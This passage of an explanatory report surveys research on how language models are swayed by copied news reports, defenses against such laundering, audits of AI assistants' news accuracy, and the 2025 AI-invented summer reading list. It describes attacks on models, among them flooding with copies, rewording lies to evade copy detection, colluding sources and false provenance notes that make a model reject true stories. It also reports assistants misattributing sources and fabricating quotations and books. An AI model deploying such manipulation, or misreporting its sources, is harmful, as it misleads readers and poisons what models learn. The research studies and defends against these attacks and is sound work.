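Both small models, however, accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the researchers could not fully explain this. When all three copies came from one newspaper, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Copies that carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News were no more persuasive than copies from invented newspapers, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them less often, perhaps because it is odd for three rival organizations to publish exactly the same sentence.

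Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent of the claims after a single report, so copies could hardly make it more credulous.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the one-source note

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. By the arithmetic above, three reprints are worth as much as one report. The model had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after one report, so if the note had only made it stop counting the copies as extra evidence, it should have accepted about 64 percent again. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning.

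Part of this result comes from forcing the model to choose. When the researchers allowed it to answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is reasonable for an unknown person and a single unverified source, and for 89 percent of the claims with one report and no note. With this option, copies affected the model more than the table suggests. It answered "True" for 11 percent of the false claims after one report and for 59 percent after three identical ones.

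The model followed only notes that gave it a reason for doubt. A false note that three identical reports were independent did not significantly change its answers. A note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story reduced acceptance from 100 to 36 percent. This pattern makes the model harder to fool with fake confirmations, but someone might get it to reject a true story by attaching a false note that the reports all came from one source.

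With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a plain table listing the original source of each report worked about as well as the note. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2, the table worked better. Neither had any effect on Phi4.

### Showing the judge one report per chain

If a model does not ignore copies, a program can remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this on a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new information. In their simulation, reports arrived over 30 days, and a second model, the judge, decided which claims the learner would train on. Each lie arrived as one original and ten copies. Half of the true claims had only one independent source. The program for finding copies grouped the reports into copy chains, and the judge saw only the earliest report from each chain.

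| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports shown | Copied lies accepted, one report per chain | True claims accepted, all reports shown | True claims accepted, one report per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

With the defense, all four judges accepted fewer lies and only slightly fewer true claims. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, since that model already accepted claims on the basis of a single report. With every report visible, Llama 3.2 was worse than having no judge at all, accepting twice as large a share of the lies as of the truths because the lies came with more copies.

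The researchers also tried simple counting rules without a judge. One, which resembles the two-source rule, accepted a claim once it had appeared in two separate chains. It let in 57 percent of the copied lies and kept out the half of the true claims that had only one source. The lies got through because the program missed 8 percent of lightly edited copies, and each missed copy looked like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of at least one miss is 57 percent, and a liar can raise it by sending out more.

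### Reworded copies and colluding sources

The program detected 92 percent of copies that had been shortened and stripped of their agency credit, the way a newspaper might edit wire copy. But when phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each paraphrased 200 articles, it detected none of the 600 rewrites, because it finds copies by their shared wording. In the simulation, showing one report per chain therefore did nothing against reworded lies.

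Similar wording can also make independent reports look like copies. Bara points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) that independent evidence may produce nearly identical reports.

Metales and colleagues developed an entity-novelty test to detect reworded copies. Someone who rewrites an article usually keeps its names, dates and figures, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to find others, such as another witness or a different estimate. The test calculates what share of these items in the later article is missing from the earlier one, and classifies the later article as a copy if the share is below 40 percent. It caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, 90 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81 percent of Llama 3.2's. When phi4 was told to add invented details to make its copies look like original reporting, the test still caught 74 percent.

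The test did much worse with journalists' articles. Two of the researchers read 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event and agreed that 63 pairs had the same source and 100 were independent. The test detected just 11 of the 63 same-source pairs, or 17 percent, though it misclassified only one independent pair as copies. Journalists who rewrite a wire story or a press release usually add names and figures. In the typical same-source pair, 57 percent of the items in the later article were new, compared with 68 percent in the typical independent pair and 21 percent in phi4's rewrites. A cutoff of 50 percent would have detected 30 percent of the same-source pairs but misclassified five of the independent ones.

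The figure is low partly because the test checks for new material anywhere in an article, while a reader needs to know whether one particular claim has a separate source. The Independent's 2006 story on oily fish had new background but borrowed quotations. An obituary of Jarre could contain a dozen facts that its writer had found independently and still include Fitzgerald's hoax quotation. Ordinary text matching was better at telling the 63 same-source pairs from the independent ones, even though the researchers had chosen pairs with little wording in common. Given one pair of each kind, it rated the same-source pair as more similar about 90 percent of the time, compared with just over 60 percent for the entity tests.

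Colluding sources defeat both methods. If two outlets agree to publish the same falsehood and each writes its own story, there is no copy to find. Phi4 accepted about 60 percent of such lies with or without the defense. The researchers suggest that agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared errors could reveal more. Ownership records might connect two colluding newspapers, but only if the two had a formal tie.

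In a final test, the researchers inserted their invented claims into 15,084 real news articles. With both detection methods and one report per chain, phi4 accepted 14 percent of the reworded claims instead of 67, and 34 percent instead of 67 when the rewrites contained invented details. For verbatim copies the rate fell from 57 to 9 percent, but that figure overstates how well the defense works, because the researchers had found those copy chains with the same program, which was almost certain to detect them again.

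Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The second drop is large because Llama 3.2 had accepted only 34 percent of the true claims to begin with. Repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

These results come from two small models and two Gemini models from 2025, and only the small models were tested on real articles. In that test, the judges read only the inserted sentence and the name of the outlet. A person or model given the whole article might detect a dateline, an agency credit or a doubtful tone. When claims are about invented people, judges also lack the background knowledge that a fact-checker would normally have. When phi4 judged false claims about subjects within its background knowledge, it accepted only 24 percent of them after three copies. Copying therefore probably has the strongest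 effect on claims about people and events outside a model's background knowledge, which include much of what is new in the news.

### Repetition without another source

Copies of a news story come from different outlets, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition affects models even when the source stays the same. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, two conflicting facts about a fictional person, organization or event. When each fact appeared once, most models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

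Then the researchers put a government agency on one side and social media users on the other. Showing the social media version twice, under two different usernames, moved the models' preference by 34 percentage points on average, and all 13 now favored it. Showing it twice under the same username had almost as large an effect, 30 points. But when a single copy carried both usernames, the preference moved by only 6 points, so the models were responding much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

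This does not fully agree with the result for Llama 3.2, which accepted no claims when three copies came from one newspaper. Schuster and colleagues tested the same model, but they asked it to choose between two conflicting answers, while Metales and colleagues asked it to accept or reject one claim. Repetition may sway a model's choice between two answers without being enough to make it accept a claim.

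Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated text. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, removed 79 percent of the repetition effect when the model compared a government source with an unattributed text. None of the models could reason step by step before answering, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for systems that can.

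Repetition can also change what a model learns. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-known facts, some of them in a false version, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. They varied the share of false statements. When it was 10 percent, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. With half the statements false, the rate was 27 to 33 percent, and with 90 or 100 percent false, it was above 55. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which is too high for the lower end.)

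As the false share grew, the models switched from one answer to the other, often quite suddenly, without becoming more hesitant. But the training material contained only these facts, so the false statements were far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary news. Churina and colleagues also did not compare copies with independent reports. In the simulated stream of Metales and colleagues, training on every copy of a lie about an invented person made the lie stick only slightly more often than training on it once (86 against 83 percent). No true version competed with the lie, so one copy may have been enough.

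### Newer models

Stronger models are often less likely to present a poorly sourced claim as established. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of five web pages about fictional subjects. In one set, every page dates the founding of a place called Veramoor to 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini presented such claims as established in 96 percent of 100 cases, GPT-4o in 72 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29 percent. The rate was 5 percent for OpenAI's o3, 2 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

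The five most careful models still accepted most well-supported claims. When the pages were based on at least two independent primary records, these models called the claim established in 79 to 100 percent of cases. Sonnet did so least often.

The models ranked differently on a harder version of the test. The researchers wrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so the original page no longer indicated that its claim was a guess, and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still clearly distinguished one shared origin from two independent ones. Haiku and Sonnet now judged most of the shared-origin claims to be established, so in the easier test they must have been reacting to the admission of guesswork and not to the pattern of citations. The neutral version is closer to the Jarre hoax, since Fitzgerald didn't mention on Wikipedia that he had made the quotation up.

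Models may fail to recognize that reports share a source, or they may recognize it and still let the number of reports sway them. Shao and colleagues removed the first problem by telling the models exactly how reliable the reports were and how strongly their errors were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then gave reports from the same source almost exactly the right weight. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without a reasoning step, gave three pure copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of 1.

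They also tested an instruction to count each source only once, using its earliest report. It made Haiku's estimates more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol did not need it. When the errors were independent, they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which left their estimates typically about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. An editor applying the two-source rule would make a similar mistake by counting two reporters from the same news agency as one source when both had attended the event and taken their own notes.

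*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested language models on written scenarios in which sources disagreed. Among other things, the scenarios varied whether the reports on one side came from separate observations. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but those of the newer GPT-6 Sol by less than one. GPT-6 Sol chose almost entirely based on which source had been right more often in the past. The scenarios had no correct answer, so this is not necessarily an error, but it shows that newer models don't always pay more attention to independence.

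Language models seem to discount exact copies more easily than different versions of the same source. Most of the models that Kawada and Kellis tested for *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave exact repetitions much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict. But Kawada and Kellis warn that three AI agents may add much less evidence than three independent sources would if the agents share a model family, a document collection or a search tool. One source can reach such agents as a summary, a translation and a critique that don't look like copies of each other.

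Even a model that has identified a shared source can lose that information when it passes its work on. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether the claims in their 100 weak cases had independent support, it answered correctly in 97. They then gave only its written summaries to the next model, as happens when one AI agent does the research and another writes the answer. The final answer presented the claim as established in 76 of the 100 cases. That number fell to 3 when they labeled each summary with GPT-4o's verdict.

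## How accurately AI assistants report the news

Experiments with invented people and doctored abstracts isolate particular weaknesses of language models, but they do not measure how often people who ask chatbots about the news get wrong answers. More people are getting news this way. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news audiences, the share of respondents who used AI assistants for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

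*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They chose 30 questions from what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the block for the test.

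Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged whether an answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions of its own, and whether it gave enough context. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Answers with a significant problem | All four | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
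|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five criteria | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Accuracy, leaving quotations aside | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Inaccurate quotations bring the accuracy figure up to 20 percent. If minor problems count too, 81 percent of answers had at least one.

Some mistakes were hallucinations or came from outdated information. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Other mistakes would be familiar to any news editor. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to its source, scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT also quoted Justin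 Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called the trade war "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought the misquotation probably came from them.

### What the 45 percent includes

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, which would fall from 45 percent to about 34 percent without it. It gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, which counted as a significant sourcing problem. In 54 percent, it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by naming a broadcaster and then linking to another site or to nothing. The organizers suspect that Gemini was responding to the request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting, which few ordinary users would make. Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors of the four assistants but did worst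 on quotations.

The EBU announced the results under the headline *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), followed by "45% of the time". But that figure includes answers that reported an event correctly and lacked a link. Of the answers that cited a participating broadcaster, 15 percent misrepresented its content through a significant inaccuracy. This is the study's closest figure to what the headline describes. The EBU's press office broadened the organization's own finding, much as university press offices did with health research.

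The graders had a stake in the results. The EBU wants regulators to hold AI companies to account, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their own stories. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 to 67 percent across broadcasters, and the organizers think differences in how people graded probably contributed to the spread.

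Only the BBC had done an earlier round, in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, which may have been better than the free versions used in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the organizers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants are known to struggle with. It is hard to say which change affected the results more.

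There seems to have been no new round of the study in 2026. When the EBU appealed for rules on AI-generated news that July, Advanced Television still gave the 2025 figures. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model before the study came out.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, Fortune (2025) reported. This older figure is equally famous but mainly of historical interest. The test measured how well the tools found and cited articles, and a tool can fail at that even if it could have summarized the article well.

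### Google's AI Overviews

For some searches, Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a Gemini model, above the ordinary results. People therefore read these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot. The EBU and BBC left AI Overviews out of their study because they often did not appear for current news questions.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the full text of the pages its overview cited. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7.0 percent, at least one page contradicted 2.7 percent, and for 1.4 percent the pages disagreed with one another. In one overview, for example, Google's model wrote that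 the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two were too favorable to the overview. The larger uncertainty comes from pages on sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which many overviews cite but whose text the researchers did not collect. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11 percent to about 5 percent. Weather searches also inflate the figure, because a forecast page may have changed by the time the researchers downloaded it.

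The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the overview reported them correctly. The overviews did better than average on health and politics, with about 95 and 94 percent of claims supported. But half of the searches were about sports and only 4 percent about politics, so the overall figure is weak evidence of how accurately the overviews report political news.

The finding soon lost some detail in the press. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gave the "1 in 9" correctly, but said that a small fraction of the unsupported cases contained fabricated claims and the rest lacked citations. In the paper, every overview had citations. About a quarter of the unsupported claims contradicted a cited page, and most of the rest did not appear on any cited page.

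### Summaries of a single article

A browser with a built-in summarizer has an easier task, because the user has already opened the article and the software only has to condense it. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each from the left, center and right. The test ran in February and March 2026 and produced 41,331 summaries.

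On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The other 14.7 percent contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88 percent, and Chrome had the lowest, at 77 percent. The outlet's politics made no significant difference.

GPT-5.5 graded the sentences and agreed with human graders on 94 percent of a sample of 880. The researchers read that sample themselves and found that most of the faults were imprecise wording or added background that tended to be true. They estimate that fewer than one sentence in a hundred was made up. That supports the "broadly accurate" in their title, but background that an outlet never published, even if true, will mislead a reader who wants to know what that outlet reported.

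### Questions built on propaganda

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, gave AI products a harder test in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or people aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so they asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) rejected that premise.

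Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures.

Meta AI gave one of the muddled answers when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published such a story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was amplified by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Checking who had made the claim would have been more useful than a caveat about whether it was true. ChatGPT checked the source when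 asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, and noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to originate with Chinese state media.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines. Chatbots had complete failures less often than the search engines did, even though a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines did.

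Google's summaries debunked the false story most of the time and Bing's usually did not, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. That objection is fair for everyday use, but the test examined how the products handle a deliberately planted falsehood, and a product that is usually accurate can still be vulnerable to one.

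According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits the experiments in which models accepted a claim more readily after seeing several copies of it.

### Changes of tone and emphasis

Even an answer with no factual error can present the news differently from its source. In the 2025 study, the EBU and BBC measured one form of this, editorialization, which they defined as an opinion or value judgment that was not in the source but that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. Journalists found a significant case in 6 percent of the 2,221 answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, and in 11 percent of Gemini's. ChatGPT, for example, cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF for a statement that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed"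 methods to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither adjective.

The browser summaries more often changed articles in the opposite direction. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each article and summary for political slant. It rated the summary as less slanted for 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones, and as neutral for 95 percent of neutral articles. The summaries toned down anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it. They toned down fear in only 21 percent of the articles that expressed it, and added it to 12 percent of those that had none.

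Some of this softening may come from errors in the ratings. GPT-5.2 agreed with human raters 80 percent of the time on slant and 74 percent on fear in a check of 25 articles and their summaries. If it wrongly labels a neutral article as slanted but correctly labels the summary as neutral, the pair counts as a reduction in bias. The effect on anger is probably too large for rating errors to explain, but the 12 percent figure for added fear could easily be noise.

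Edge reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones. All three browsers softened articles favorable to Republicans more often than articles hostile to them (on average, 41 percent compared with 23 percent). Xia and colleagues think writers may simply express support and hostility in different ways, some of which survive summarizing better than others.

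Whether softening is an improvement depends on the article. Removing a loaded adjective from a report on a budget vote seems harmless. Removing the anger from a columnist's argument misrepresents the column, and an alarming tone may be appropriate in an article about a massacre. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that tone can convey how urgent or important an event is. Reducing bias by softening every summary will therefore sometimes make a summary less faithful to its source.

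Framing can also influence how a model judges an event before it writes about it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, wrote five versions of a Chinese headline for each of 60 events, 30 real and 30 invented. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0) then rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, on five-point scales. Compared with a plain headline, an emotional one with an approximate number raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

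The models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading, yet the same kind of headline still raised their estimates of how severe the event was. Cancer-trial abstracts with spin had a similar effect on models that were good at detecting spin. When Zhou and Zhang supplied the article as well as the headline, the headlines' effect on severity estimates shrank by 54 to 80 percent, depending on the model. They give no margins of error for the ratings, but the ratings from all four models shifted in the same direction. The result is relevant to any system that sorts or condenses stories from headlines alone, as Apple's alert summaries did.

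### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

Xia and colleagues found that 17 percent of the sentences in browser summaries were unsupported, and presented this as reassuring. Xu and colleagues presented a lower figure, 11 percent of claims unsupported in AI Overviews, as a concern. These figures don't show which product is better, because a sentence can contain several claims and count as unsupported if only one of them is. The two teams also used different models as graders.

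Several teams have tested AI Overviews, and their results depend heavily on the method. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,474 overviews on medical questions and used a program called HallOumi to check statements with citations. The program rated only 47 percent of them as supported by the cited text. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95 percent of health claims in the same product. They accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview, even if the page put the claim in vaguer terms, which probably explains part of the gap.

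Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews, written by Gemini 3, on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. The overviews contained the right answer 91 percent of the time, but only 39 percent were both right and fully supported by their sources. Google replied that the question set contains errors, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. Such errors would affect the 91 percent figure more than the gap between the two figures, because the check of whether sources support an overview does not use the answer key.

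| What people tested | Unit | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four assistants, news questions | Answer | A significant problem on any of five criteria | 45% |
| Six chatbots, state propaganda | Answer | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| Browser summaries of one article | Sentence | The article does not support it | 17% |
| AI Overviews, trending searches | Claim | The cited pages do not support it | 11% |
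| AI Overviews, trending searches | Overview | At least one unsupported claim | 58% |
| AI Overviews, medical questions | Cited statement | The cited text does not support it | 53% |
| AI Overviews, factual questions | Overview | Wrong answer | 9% |
| AI Overviews, factual questions | Overview | Wrong answer or an unsupported claim | 61% |

The 11 percent and 58 percent figures come from the same overviews. A typical overview contains about a dozen claims, so most overviews contain at least one error even though the error rate per claim is low.

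Some of these studies tested whether sources supported the assistants' answers, and others tested whether the answers were true. A faithful summary of the black plastic paper would have passed only the first kind of test. NPR compared answers with fact-checkers' findings, so it measured truth on one narrow kind of question. The Tow Center measured only whether a tool could identify an article.

The EBU and BBC excluded refusals from their grading, while NewsGuard counts them as failures to debunk. In NewsGuard's August 2026 audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53 percent of pro-China falsehoods, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) explains that the gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A user who gets no answer is no better informed, but has not been told anything false.

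### Compared with what?

Defenders of AI assistants can reasonably object that nobody graded human journalists the same way. The EBU and BBC concede that all media organizations sometimes make the kinds of errors they looked for. They reply that news organizations have robust processes for correcting these errors, but they didn't measure news organizations' errors or corrections.

The right comparison depends on what the reader would otherwise do. Someone using a browser's summarizer has the article open, so every unsupported sentence leaves them worse off than reading it would. Someone with a question about a rumor would probably have searched the web, so NPR's comparison with search engines is useful. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed hours to check a single answer, so a reader who plans to verify everything would save time by reading the sources directly.

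The best-known figure for newspapers comes from *Accuracy Matters* (2005), in which Scott Maier of the University of Oregon surveyed 4,800 people about stories that had used them as sources in 14 American newspapers. They found errors in 61 percent of local news and feature stories. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists found at least a minor factual inaccuracy in 48 percent of answers, again excluding quotations. By these figures, the assistants of 2025 look slightly more accurate than the newspapers of 20 years earlier.

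But the people Maier surveyed knew the facts firsthand, such as how their names were spelled, what they had told the reporter and what had happened at a meeting. A journalist in Prague who grades an answer about the bombing of Yemen has no such knowledge and will miss errors that a witness would catch. Maier's respondents could also complain about matters of judgment, such as a missing fact or misplaced emphasis, which the EBU and BBC graded separately. People who felt badly treated by a story may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

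The tasks also differed. Many of Maier's reporters had gathered facts that nobody had published before, while the assistants were answering questions on subjects that news organizations had already covered, so an equal error rate would be a worse result for the assistants. Maier's figure makes it unreasonable to assume that newspaper stories are nearly free of errors, but it doesn't show whether an assistant adds more mistakes to a published article than a reporter does when rewriting one.

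Researchers could compare AI assistants with reporters by asking reporters to answer the same 30 questions from the same published articles, on a deadline, and mixing the two sets of answers before grading.

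## AI-written errors that passed through newsrooms

People who ask a chatbot about the news get its answer without an editor in between. When a journalist asks a chatbot, the journalist should check the answer and an editor should check the journalist's work. In 2025 and 2026, invented books and quotations got past both checks, and the people involved have explained in some detail how it happened.

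### Ten books that nobody wrote

On Thursday, May 15, 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer included a summer guide called "Heat Index", which the Chicago Sun-Times carried that Sunday. Both papers had bought it from King Features, a unit of the media company Hearst that supplies newspapers with comics, puzzles and advice columns. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, wrote much of the guide, including a list of 15 summer books. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes an apology by Melissa Bell, who runs the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times. Bell said there were ten false titles and descriptions.

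The list credited real authors with books they had not written. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reports that it named Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, as the author of *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller about an AI system that has secretly become conscious. Min Jin Lee said on X that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing it, according to Bauder's (2025) *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. A few of the recommended books were real, such as Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*.

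Buscaglia told The Washington Post that he started on the guide in February, without knowing which newspapers would run it. He said he considered looking at the book-rating site Goodreads or calling local bookstores, but instead asked a chatbot, either ChatGPT or Claude (he wasn't sure which), and did not check the answer. IBJ carried the Post's report as *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, mention only ChatGPT.

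Neither report includes the conversation, so it is unclear whether the chatbot searched the web. A model that answers from its training alone has little information about forthcoming novels, but its training included many publishers' descriptions, and it can easily write another.

Buscaglia would have done better to use press releases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) quotes a social media user who pointed out that publishers would have loved to send information about their new books. A list made from publicity material would have been churnalism, but it would at least have named real books.

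The rest of the guide had similar problems. An article on hammocks quoted Mark Ellison as a resource manager at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison, who runs his own company in the area, told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia. He had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board and guessed that this was why the chatbot had produced his name. Another article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University whom the university had never heard of.

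Buscaglia was surprised to hear about Ellison because he thought he had credited the quotation to a magazine or website, as he usually did. If he found a cocktail on Oprah Winfrey's website, for example, he would write that the recommendation came from there. Such attribution works reasonably well as long as the website exists and recommends the drink, but with a chatbot's answer, he needed to check both.

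The chatbot created the false titles, and everyone after Buscaglia inherited them. To catch the errors, somebody had to look up the books, which takes about a minute per title.

### Why neither newspaper looked them up

Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had sent King Features his first draft, which the company apparently accepted without substantive changes. Bauder, reporting for the Associated Press, could not establish who at King Features was responsible for editing it. The company said that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it, and that it would no longer work with him. (Fortune ran Bauder's story under a headline about a newspaper firing a writer. King Features is not a newspaper, and Buscaglia was a freelancer.)

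Nobody at the Sun-Times reviewed the guide. Victor Lim, a vice president at the paper's parent organization, told 404 Media that the paper had never reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features. The Sun-Times had wrongly assumed that King Features would have its editors check them because it was also in the newspaper business, according to the article, *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. British newspapers had long treated Press Association copy in much the same way.

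The Sun-Times's circulation department, not its newsroom, had bought the guide to save money, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. Bell counted her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes. The Inquirer's publisher said that paper's newsroom had no part in producing the guide either. But both papers had put their logos on the cover, so readers had good reason to think their journalists had worked on it.

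Staff shortages can't be the whole explanation. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the newspaper had just cut its editorial staff by 20 percent, but it had not checked the King Features inserts when it had more staff either, and the arrangement was older than Bell's time as chief executive, which began in September 2024. Low pay may have mattered more for the writer. Buscaglia worked on his freelance articles late at night after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

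King Features and the Inquirer both had rules against AI-generated content, while the Sun-Times had only a draft policy. The rules made no difference because they relied on the writer to admit he had used AI. An ordinary requirement to check that recommended books exist would have caught the mistake, whether a chatbot or a person had invented the title.

Readers did the checking. On the Monday evening, a book blogger who calls herself Tina TBR posted a photo of the list on Instagram and noted that many of the titles were fake. By Tuesday morning the photo had spread on Bluesky. When an executive alerted Bell, she thought the picture was an AI-generated joke. Some of the coverage then introduced a small mistake. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* gives the first title as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende, but 404 Media gave it as *Tidewater*.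 The Inquirer did too, crediting 404 Media for the title even though the Inquirer had printed the list itself.

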